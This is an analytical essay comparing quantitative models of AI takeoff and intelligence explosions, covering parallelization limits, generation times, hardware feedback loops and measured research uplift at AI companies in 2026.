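Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the simulation gives, mainly because the simulation leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to change than software, but he thinks a year might be enough for the changes to matter. He also expects a company with abundant AI labour to switch to kinds of research that need less compute. He is still very uncertain, and told AXRP that his 80th percentile was about ten years.

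The adjustments raise the chance of superintelligence within three years much more than the chance within one. This may be because new chips and factories sustain explosions that would otherwise have stalled, but arrive too late to speed up the fastest ones.

In the simulations, takeoff also tends to be faster if coding automation comes early. Among runs with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more strongly than the AI 2027 scenario, about twice the share among all runs. Early automation suggests that each unit of compute and research adds a lot of capability, which would also speed up the takeoff that follows. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is real. He thinks takeoff could be extremely fast if automation comes late, because companies will have accumulated far more chips by then.

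### Why coding automation moved back

AI Futures Project reported that the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. The size of the shift depends on which version of the old model one compares. With median parameters, the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one gives December 2031. The team broke down the larger difference of five years as follows:

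| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-ups from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest delay comes partly from correcting the earlier mistake about diminishing returns. The old model also overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research before a superhuman coder existed. About half of that overestimate came from a bug, and the rest from an optimistic interpolation method. The team says these changes to the model shifted the team's views more than any new evidence about AI did.

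### Revisions during 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed much of this delay, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and tested newer models, Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both men's medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task moved about a year and a half earlier.

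The AXRP interview appeared in August 2026, but the dates Lifland gave in it match the December forecasts. He put the automated coder at 2032 and expert-level AI at 2035, but expected only about 1.25 years between them. These figures are consistent because the wait for the automated coder and the wait from then until expert-level AI each have a small chance of lasting decades, which makes the median total wait longer than the sum of the two median waits.

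By August the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons. It acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. The team gives uplift the most weight.

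A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, defined as the speed-up minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the automated coder in May 2028. His rough lower bound for the current speed-up, from a METR study, was only 1.04. Starting from that value, the gain would take 44 months to reach 19, which would delay the milestone to spring 2030.

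All three methods gave similar dates, slightly earlier than in April, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the parameters for every method. The team admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

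The August version also simulates the training run needed to put software improvements to use, which earlier versions had applied immediately. This change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, although retraining made almost no difference in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. To allow for delays the model may still be missing, Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, gives a 25% chance that something keeps the step from automated coder to expert-level AI from taking less than six months. The team says its forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down.

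New evidence, however, led Lifland to raise both of his taste parameters. Early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research indicated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The next table shows how the change affects the feedback loop if β stays at 0.315, compute is constant and retraining takes no time.

| Estimates | Rate at which AI taste improves | Best researcher compared with median | r (= m/β) | Starting speed-up needed for five OOMs in a year |
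|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7× | 0.79 | 9× |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4× | 0.91 | 7× |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35× | 1.13 | 5× |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4× | 1.19 | 5× |

Some of the authors' estimates are therefore above the threshold for a taste-only singularity, and others are below it. This disagreement matters less for reaching five OOMs in a year, because it changes the required starting speed-up by less than a factor of two.

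### Criticism of the structure and calibration

Thomas Kwa built a much smaller model to see how many of these details were necessary. His model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters, compared with the 33 he counted in the AI Futures Model. His main objection was to the larger model's dependence on time horizons. Changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures team had responded to an earlier complaint about complexity by saying that five parameters have most of the influence and that users can switch off several features. In August the team moved to coding uplift, which largely concedes the point about time horizons.

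A reader of the December announcement made a related objection. The team argues that time horizons must grow faster than exponentially, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The reader argued that this is a property of the metric and doesn't mean AI will be able to automate research any sooner. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that a model can replace human coders. That answers the objection only if the team knows how long the horizon has to be, and his and Kokotajlo's estimates of that had differed by a factor of more than 40.

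Kwa's model leaves out time horizons and research taste, and AI never fully automates the work. It still reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032 in the median case. In most runs, software improves by three to seven OOMs over the nine years to 2035. Kwa notes that his assumptions rule out faster-than-exponential growth unless the inputs also grow that way, so his result isn't evidence against an explosion. It does show that rapid automation can happen without feedback from research taste, while five OOMs in a single year would need something like that feedback.

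METR also questioned the ceiling on research when either labour or compute is scarce. Lifland had told Kwa that he included the ceiling because, if σ were exactly 1, infinite compute would allow infinite progress even with a fixed staff, which he found implausible. Kwa found this less implausible and pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period. The choice of σ makes little difference over that range. With the weights above, multiplying coding labour by 100 raises experiment throughput 2.0-fold in the AI Futures Model and would raise it 2.2-fold if σ were 1.

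A bigger problem with β is that the team fits it to past progress, so its value depends on how strongly extra labour and compute are assumed to have affected that progress. The combined exponent on labour and compute is about 0.6 in the AI Futures Model and between 0.8 and 1 in Kwa's. Using Kwa's exponents would raise β by about half. In Forethought's equation, λ would rise along with β and leave r unchanged. But m comes from separate evidence about taste and would not change, so Lifland's original r would fall from 0.79 to about 0.5.

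Readers also doubted that taste is a single quantity that rises with effective compute. One argued that researchers acquire taste from the results of their experiments, and that taste loses value as research moves into unfamiliar territory. If so, a shortage of chips would also slow the improvement of taste, an effect the equations omit. In a comment on the December post, Kwa asked whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 50 times the taste. The team answered that the limits on taste slow its growth, and that a survey of 12 people roughly supported the assumed pattern among human researchers. The survey can't show whether the pattern continues above the human range, and the fastest explosions in the model depend on taste far above it.

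## Models with limits on parallel work, delays between rounds and hardware research

In the common equation, software can improve at any speed given enough extra labour, because the parallel-work exponent λ reduces what each extra researcher adds but never to zero. Leaving compute aside, the millionfold increase in research effort that Aschenbrenner imagined would make software double about every 50 minutes at Davidson and Houlden's median λ of 0.6. Three theoretical papers from July and August 2026 each change one assumption. Capping useful parallel work or adding a delay between rounds of improvement makes an explosion harder, while automating research on hardware as well as software makes it easier.

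### A cap on useful parallel work

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a factory where robots build robots. The factory won't become twice as productive in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team. Someone has to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and doubling productivity will probably take several rounds of this. A good simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many ideas at once, but without one, extra people can't shorten the sequence.

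Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and recombine the results. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project make use of more AI agents at a time. Research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for using them together. Applied to labour in Forethought's equation, this gives

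growth rate of S ∝ min(L, P)^(λα) · S^(−β)

where P is the largest workforce that a company can use productively at once. With fully automated research, L grows in proportion to S. Suppose P grows as S^π. If π is 1 or more and the cap starts above the workforce, it never matters. If π is below 1, the cap eventually takes over, and the feedback loop behaves as if r were π times its usual value.

This reproduces Trammell's three cases. At Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, progress accelerates as usual if π is at least 1, and accelerates more slowly if π is between 0.83 and 1. At exactly 0.83, automation raises the growth rate once and progress then stays exponential, while below 0.83 progress slows.

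The next table shows what happens in the first year if research labour jumps 1,000-fold and then grows with the software. It uses an r of 1.2, a λα of 0.3 and the sixfold yearly trend, with no ceiling on software.

| Growth of the cap each time software improves tenfold | OOMs in the first year, cap starting at 1,000 times today's workforce | OOMs in the first year, cap starting at 30 times today's workforce |
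|---|---|---|
| 10× (π = 1) | 10.8 | 2.5 |
| 6.8× (π = 0.83) | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 3.2× (π = 0.5) | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| None (π = 0) | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Trammell focuses mostly on π, which determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Whether software gains five orders of magnitude in a year depends at least as much on the starting level of the cap. If a company can use only 30 times today's workforce at first, software gains at most half of those orders of magnitude, even if the cap rises as fast as the software improves.

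Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together, because AI researchers can begin with identical weights and context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

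Historical data provide little evidence about the cap. Trammell thinks that researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to coordinate them, so the past growth of software mostly reflects the number of researchers. In his model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Ho and Whitfill similarly warned in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the usual equation is probably misleading far outside observed conditions, partly because research is hard to do in parallel.

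#### Faster thinking

So far the cap applies only to the number of researchers. Trammell treats smarter AI as a separate source of progress that the cap doesn't limit, and faster thinking also partly avoids the cap.

If extra copies were useless but the AI thought 30 times as fast as a person, the speed in Davidson and Houlden's definition of ASARA, research would go 5.5 times as fast with a labour weight α of 0.5. Software would then gain 2.2 OOMs in the first year if the AI's speed stayed the same. If the company instead turned every software improvement into more speed, using Steinhardt's exchange rate of k³ copies for one copy that runs k² times as fast, five OOMs would take about nine months. By then the AI would be thinking about 65,000 times as fast as a person, compared with the hundredfold speedup Aschenbrenner expected.

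Faster thinking also can't shorten an experiment, a limit the common equation leaves out. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, which Trammell calls serial depth. More chips allow more runs side by side, but finishing a single run sooner takes faster chips or some other technical advance. If an improvement takes ten days of thinking and then five days of training, infinitely fast thought would only cut the total from 15 days to five, a threefold gain.

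A company also cannot avoid working in sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters. Storing every possible version of it with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

He proposes measuring the cap by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Since every group would start from the same software, the comparison would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers could then see how many agents can work together before additional ones mostly duplicate work, and how much that number changes with better coordination tools. This would provide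 both numbers in the table, at least for small models.

### Delays between rounds

Trammell's sequential steps take time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how that time affects growth. Ord objects that the usual equations are continuous. In these equations, each tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. Real improvements arrive in rounds, and he calls the length of a round the generation time.

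The common equation reaches infinity in finite time whenever r is above 1. Ord proves that when progress comes in rounds, this "singularity" requires the improvements to add up to infinity and the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a constant gain per round produces a singularity. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the round), the total time grows without limit, so there can be no singularity however large each gain is.

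Ord uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making chips faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. But if each new generation of chips takes at least six months to bring into use, speed doubles three times in the first three and a half years and twice a year after that, which is ordinary exponential growth.

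Ord thinks some minimum of this kind is very likely. A loop that improves AI can take seconds (an agent rewriting its own scaffolding), months (better pretraining) or decades (a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology). The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slow ones advance too. Davidson and Houlden found that retraining made almost no difference in their simulation, but they allowed training runs to keep getting shorter.

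Chan and colleagues' calculation shows how much a fixed delay slows progress. In the first row of the table, feedback is continuous, as in their calculation. In the other rows, software keeps improving during a round, but the automated researchers start using the improvements only when the round ends. In the last column, research is eight times as fast from the start, which is Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up.

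| Time between rounds | Time to five OOMs, starting at today's pace | Time to five OOMs, starting at 8 times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 months | 2.3 months |
| 1 month | 25 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 34 months | 12 months |

The delay slows the fastest explosions most. With continuous feedback, an eightfold speed-up makes everything happen eight times as soon, but with three-month rounds, five OOMs arrive less than three times as soon. That calculation uses aggressive exponents. With the milder values in Trammell's table and eight times today's pace, a three-month delay lengthens the time to five OOMs from about seven months to eleven and a half. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier training runs can currently take three months or more, although companies can improve a model between runs.

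Delays between rounds of research could rule out software improving by five orders of magnitude in three months without ruling it out in a year. To improve that much in a year, software would have to double every 22 days on average, but growth wouldn't have to accelerate. Rounds that each took 22 days and doubled software would be enough. If rounds took three months, each would have to improve software about 18-fold, compared with about 1.6-fold over three months on the trend of sixfold improvement a year.

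#### The likely shape of an explosion

Ord describes how a minimum generation time might shape an explosion. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. Automation then shortens the rounds, and growth accelerates until the rounds can't get any shorter. After that, progress is exponential again but much faster, until it levels off as software approaches its limits. In the middle, growth would look like what the common equation produces with an r above 1.

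Ord argues that a company can't confirm or rule out a singularity by measuring its own progress over a limited range, because the outcome depends on how growth behaves beyond that range. In his example, some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which never reaches infinity. It would still grow by five orders of magnitude in about 15 months, and by more than nine in the second year. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

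He also warns that some measures of AI could go to infinity without much happening. If an AI system became perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, its average time between mistakes would become infinite, even though its success rate had only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon works somewhat like this. Effective compute also has a limitation, since even an unlimited amount might not make today's designs good at work that is hard to check. Five OOMs of effective compute might therefore bring less progress in some fields than in others.

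Ord says models that treat software progress only as efficiency gains describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. They may set a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Greater intelligence would improve the quality of each round, but his theorem still requires the rounds to keep getting shorter.

He gives reasons to expect a minimum but doesn't estimate whether it is a day or several months. In the table above, whether five OOMs fit into a year depends on that difference.

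### Software and hardware research together

The slowest loops in Ord's account involve hardware, which most models of a software explosion hold fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these loops. It models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software provides more automated researchers for chip design, and better chips run more automated researchers for software.

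An earlier set of slides by the same four people, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), opens with Aschenbrenner's forecast. The 2026 paper identifies two kinds of feedback loop. Technological loops run between research sectors, while economic loops run through output, because a richer economy can pay for more research. GATE contains only the economic kind, since its AI never does research. According to Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

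#### The threshold with two sectors

A stripped-down version with software S, hardware H and no economic loop shows how the strengths combine. Suppose AI does all software research and a share a of hardware research, while the amount spent on chips stays the same. The number of automated researchers is then proportional to S × H, and leaving out experiments,

growth rate of S ∝ (S·H)^λ · S^(−β)

growth rate of H ∝ (S·H)^(a·λ_H) · H^(−β_H)

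where λ_H and β_H are the hardware versions of the two exponents. Write r_H for λ_H/β_H. If the number of automated researchers grows by 1% a year, diminishing returns let software keep growing by r% and hardware by a·r_H%. Together, those improvements increase the number of researchers by (r + a·r_H)%. The loop therefore accelerates if

r + a·r_H > 1

If no hardware research is automated, a is zero and the threshold for r is still 1, but some automation can lower it. Hardware contributes a lot to the sum because its returns have historically been high. Davidson's earlier estimate of r_H was about 7, which is probably too high, so the table also gives the result for half that value.

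| r for software | Share of hardware research that AI must do if r_H = 7 | Share if r_H = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% |

Better chips also run more experiments, which lowers the threshold further. If thinking and experiments each provide half of research input and r is 0.5, the required share in the middle column falls from 7.1% to 4.8%.

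These small shares fit the paper's main numerical result. In Davidson and colleagues' simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in the other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Someone who believes that fixed compute lowers r to about 0.5, as Ho and Whitfill's correction implies, could therefore still expect an explosion once hardware research is part of the feedback loop.

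#### Work that only people can do

The simplified version assumes that AI labour can make up for the tasks that people still do. If those tasks are bottlenecks, 5% automation achieves much less than this version implies. Davidson and colleagues report that their result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues take this to show that an explosion is possible in principle, and add that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how strongly they would hold back research.

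In Tadepalli's model, tasks substitute poorly for one another, so even with unlimited AI labour, research input can't exceed the human staff divided by h^(1/(1−σ)), where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's central σ of 0.61, halving h raises this ceiling 5.9-fold. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times the research input of the staff alone.

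Progress keeps accelerating against that ceiling only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly as it gets better. Suppose h falls in proportion to A^(−μ), where A is the level of the AI. The condition is then

λμ/(1 − σ) > β

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and μ has to be above 0.325. This means that the share of tasks done by humans must fall by slightly more than half each time AI improves tenfold. If it falls more slowly, the remaining human tasks eventually make up most of the cost of research, and growth slows.

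In this model, more capable AI raises the ceiling on research by reducing the number of human tasks, but software must also become more efficient to supply the labour that moves research towards that ceiling. Tadepalli compares these efficiency gains to population growth, which economists' models of this type need for sustained growth. Without efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of AI researchers.

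#### Hardware within a single year

Software heading for a singularity within six years would easily gain five OOMs in the final year, but it could progress much more slowly before then. If progress started at the sixfold yearly trend and followed the usual smooth curve to infinity in exactly six years, software would gain only about 0.85 OOM in the first year, barely more than the trend. The first 12-month period with a gain of five OOMs would begin after about four and a half years.

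By the end of that period, software would have improved by more than 11 OOMs in total, which is about Davidson and Houlden's median ceiling. Progress would probably have started to slow before then, unless much of the gain came from hardware. A large initial speed-up from automation would make all of this happen earlier, but that speed-up would come from software research, not the hardware loop.

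Ord's delays also affect this model the most, because new chips have to be designed and manufactured before they can run automated researchers. If that takes two years, only three rounds fit into the six years, and none finishes in the first year. Hardware research can keep an explosion going when software research alone would not, but it adds little support for Aschenbrenner's claim about one year, which still depends on how much a company can do with the chips it already has.

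## Measured gains inside AI companies and the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

No company has fully automated its AI research, but several now publish figures on how much of it AI does. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much a better model would have to help research for progress to speed up without more staff or chips. By their rough calculation, the gains so far are about 60% of what is needed. That figure depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, and it is hard to compare with the companies' own measurements.

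### How much a better model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone keeps raising the growth rate of AI capabilities while staff, chips and other outside inputs stay constant. Full automation doesn't guarantee this, and a company could pass the threshold while it still employs human researchers. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

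Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better software) > 1

The return to research is λ/β in the notation of the earlier equations. If AI does all the thinking and the amount of thinking grows in proportion to software, the product of the other two quantities is α, and the condition becomes r > 1. The general condition therefore extends this familiar threshold to partly automated research.

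Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For acceleration to sustain itself, each ECI point must therefore add at least 1/6.5 ≈ 0.154 to the logarithm of research effort, which they give as 15%. Anthropic would be at this threshold if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research 15% more productive.

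The estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

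The fourfold gain corresponds to an r of about 0.56. Even this is probably too high, because the survey asked about people's work, and experiments make up much of research. If thinking provides half of research input, making it four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the equivalent r falls to 0.28.

The assumed trend in software matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, but also cite one of tenfold for the whole development process, and the central estimate from Ho and colleagues was sixfold. The next table varies only this trend and keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

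| Yearly gain in software | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Equivalent of r if research effort rose 4× | Equivalent of r if research effort rose 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3× | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6× | 9% | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10× | 7% | 1.2 | 0.59 |

The reported gain is almost exactly at the threshold at sixfold a year and above it at tenfold. But a trend measured recently may already include AI's help. In that case, research effort has grown by more than threefold a year, and the return to research is lower than assumed in the table.

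An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain came in the last four points, the return over those points was 19%, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

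### The weakness of the survey figure

The fourfold gain comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so 16 points may be the wrong divisor. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers gave gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of how useful staff found its models, and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It added that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

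Estimates also differ on how much such a gain would speed up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would require about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly a fortyfold uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fivefold uplift would be enough, if uplift means how much faster each person works. If progress follows a power of labour speed, a fourfold uplift makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

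Anthropic has since moved towards the higher figure. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Either the uplift had grown several times over by then or, as seems more likely, the original conversion was too pessimistic.

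### What the companies' spending would reveal

To avoid surveys, Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating each input's share of the research budget as its share of research input, as Ho and Whitfill do. So if a company spends 20% of its research budget on running AI models as researchers, 10% more AI labour should add about 2% to research effort.

A more capable model also does more with the same computation. Cunningham and colleagues infer that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more copies of the model, based on older studies of how well longer thinking substitutes for more training. Multiplying that percentage by the spending share gives the gain in research effort per ECI point.

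The threshold can then be expressed as the share of research spending that goes to running AI. If one point is worth 30% more copies, that share must be at least 51%. If one point is worth only 15% more, even a company that spent its entire research budget on running AI would fall slightly short. If software improves sixfold a year, the required shares are 31% and 63% respectively.

No company publishes this share, so Cunningham and colleagues put it near the top of their list of data requests. They also ask for the shares that go to staff, experiments and data, and for recent training compute figures, which would help establish how fast algorithms are improving. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at no more than 1%.

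OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer, because it compares the use of agents with the cost of staff. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI spends less than these figures, because list prices exceed what the computation costs it.

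Suppose, as a guess, that AI use cost OpenAI as much as salaries do. If salaries and research compute kept their 2024 proportions, running AI would take up 29% of the budget, and each ECI point would raise research effort by at most 9%. This happens to match the estimate from the staff survey, but both estimates involve too much guesswork for the agreement to mean much.

### The share of research that AI completes

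The figures that get the most attention are shares of tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen.

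Anthropic measures the proportion of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this proportion rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI's figure is a success rate for tasks of one length that people chose to hand over, presumably ones they thought an agent might manage, and it leaves out longer projects. Anthropic's figure is meant to cover the work as a whole, but it depends on how the company divides work into units and what counts as high-level supervision. OpenAI's higher number therefore doesn't show that its research is more automated.

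#### Half the work for free

Neither percentage is a speed-up. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, and AI takes over 20 hours of that work while the other 20 take as long as before. A project that used to take a week now takes half a week, so the researcher finishes twice as many. A later model that did the automated half a thousand times better or faster would not increase this gain, because each project would still take the researcher 20 hours.

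Doubling the speed of all thinking less than doubles the speed of AI progress. With a labour weight α of 0.5, software improves only 1.4 times as fast, because experiments take as long as before. If chips provided half of overall progress and their number kept growing at the usual rate, overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast. Time spent checking the AI's work reduces the gain further. If the researcher spends four hours a week on this, the project takes 24 hours instead of 20, and the initial speedup is 1.7 times instead of two.

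The example assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. Researchers gain more if they can use extra free work to save some of the other kind, for instance by writing more analysis code to make results easier to interpret. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, making half the tasks free could raise research output up to 5.9-fold if AI labour is unlimited. The same 50% could therefore mean a twofold or a nearly sixfold speed-up, before counting the time spent on checking.

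The fixed-proportions case shows why a one-time gain differs from a self-sustaining acceleration. Once AI does half the work for free, better AI helps only by taking over more of the remaining half. If f is the share that AI does, research labour is 1/(1 − f) times as fast as without AI. Each ECI point must raise f by at least 0.154 × (1 − f)/α to meet the original threshold, where α is 0.5 in the table.

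| Share of work AI does for free | Speed of research labour | Pace of software | Rise in the share needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3× | 1.2× | 23 percentage points |
| 50% | 2× | 1.4× | 15 |
| 75% | 4× | 2× | 8 |
| 90% | 10× | 3.2× | 3 |
| 99% | 100× | 10× | 0.3 |

The requirement falls quickly because each additional percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining work. Going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth of it, while going from 98% to 99% removes half.

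Anthropic's models have improved by roughly one ECI point a month since February 2025. If OpenAI's models improved at the same rate, the share of its work done by AI rose by about three percentage points for each ECI point, compared with five at Anthropic. Even if both companies' figures are treated as true shares of all work, which is generous in OpenAI's case, neither company is close to the requirement at its present level. If the shares kept rising at these rates, Anthropic would reach the threshold when AI did about 84% of the work, and OpenAI at about 89%. If models are now gaining two points a month, those figures become 92% and 95%. The last tasks will probably resist automation longer than the earlier ones did, which would further delay reaching the threshold.

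A company could therefore see a modest speed-up for a long time and then pass the threshold fairly abruptly, so a low multiplier at 26% is weak evidence about what happens at 90%.

#### Counting code

Shares of code are even harder to interpret. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reported that engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents coding agents as one stage on the way to AI that can build its own successors.

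Kwa argues that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. If engineers spent half their time on work other than coding, and every project still needed the same mix of the two, even instant coding could only double their code output. Output rose eightfold, so the mix must have changed. Engineers may be spending far more of their time directing code, or producing code they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing.

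A writer on Redwood Research's blog similarly guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. In another discussion on Redwood Research's site, a commenter called the fraction of work done by AI nearly useless as a measure, because having AI changes which work a company does. That overstates the problem if the definition stays the same from month to month, since a rise from 1% to 26% in five months must reflect some real change. But nobody can tell from the percentage alone how much research the company would have lost without AI.

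### The measured pace at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A more direct test is whether models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough such test so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

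The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

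Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed where they depended on redacted material. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

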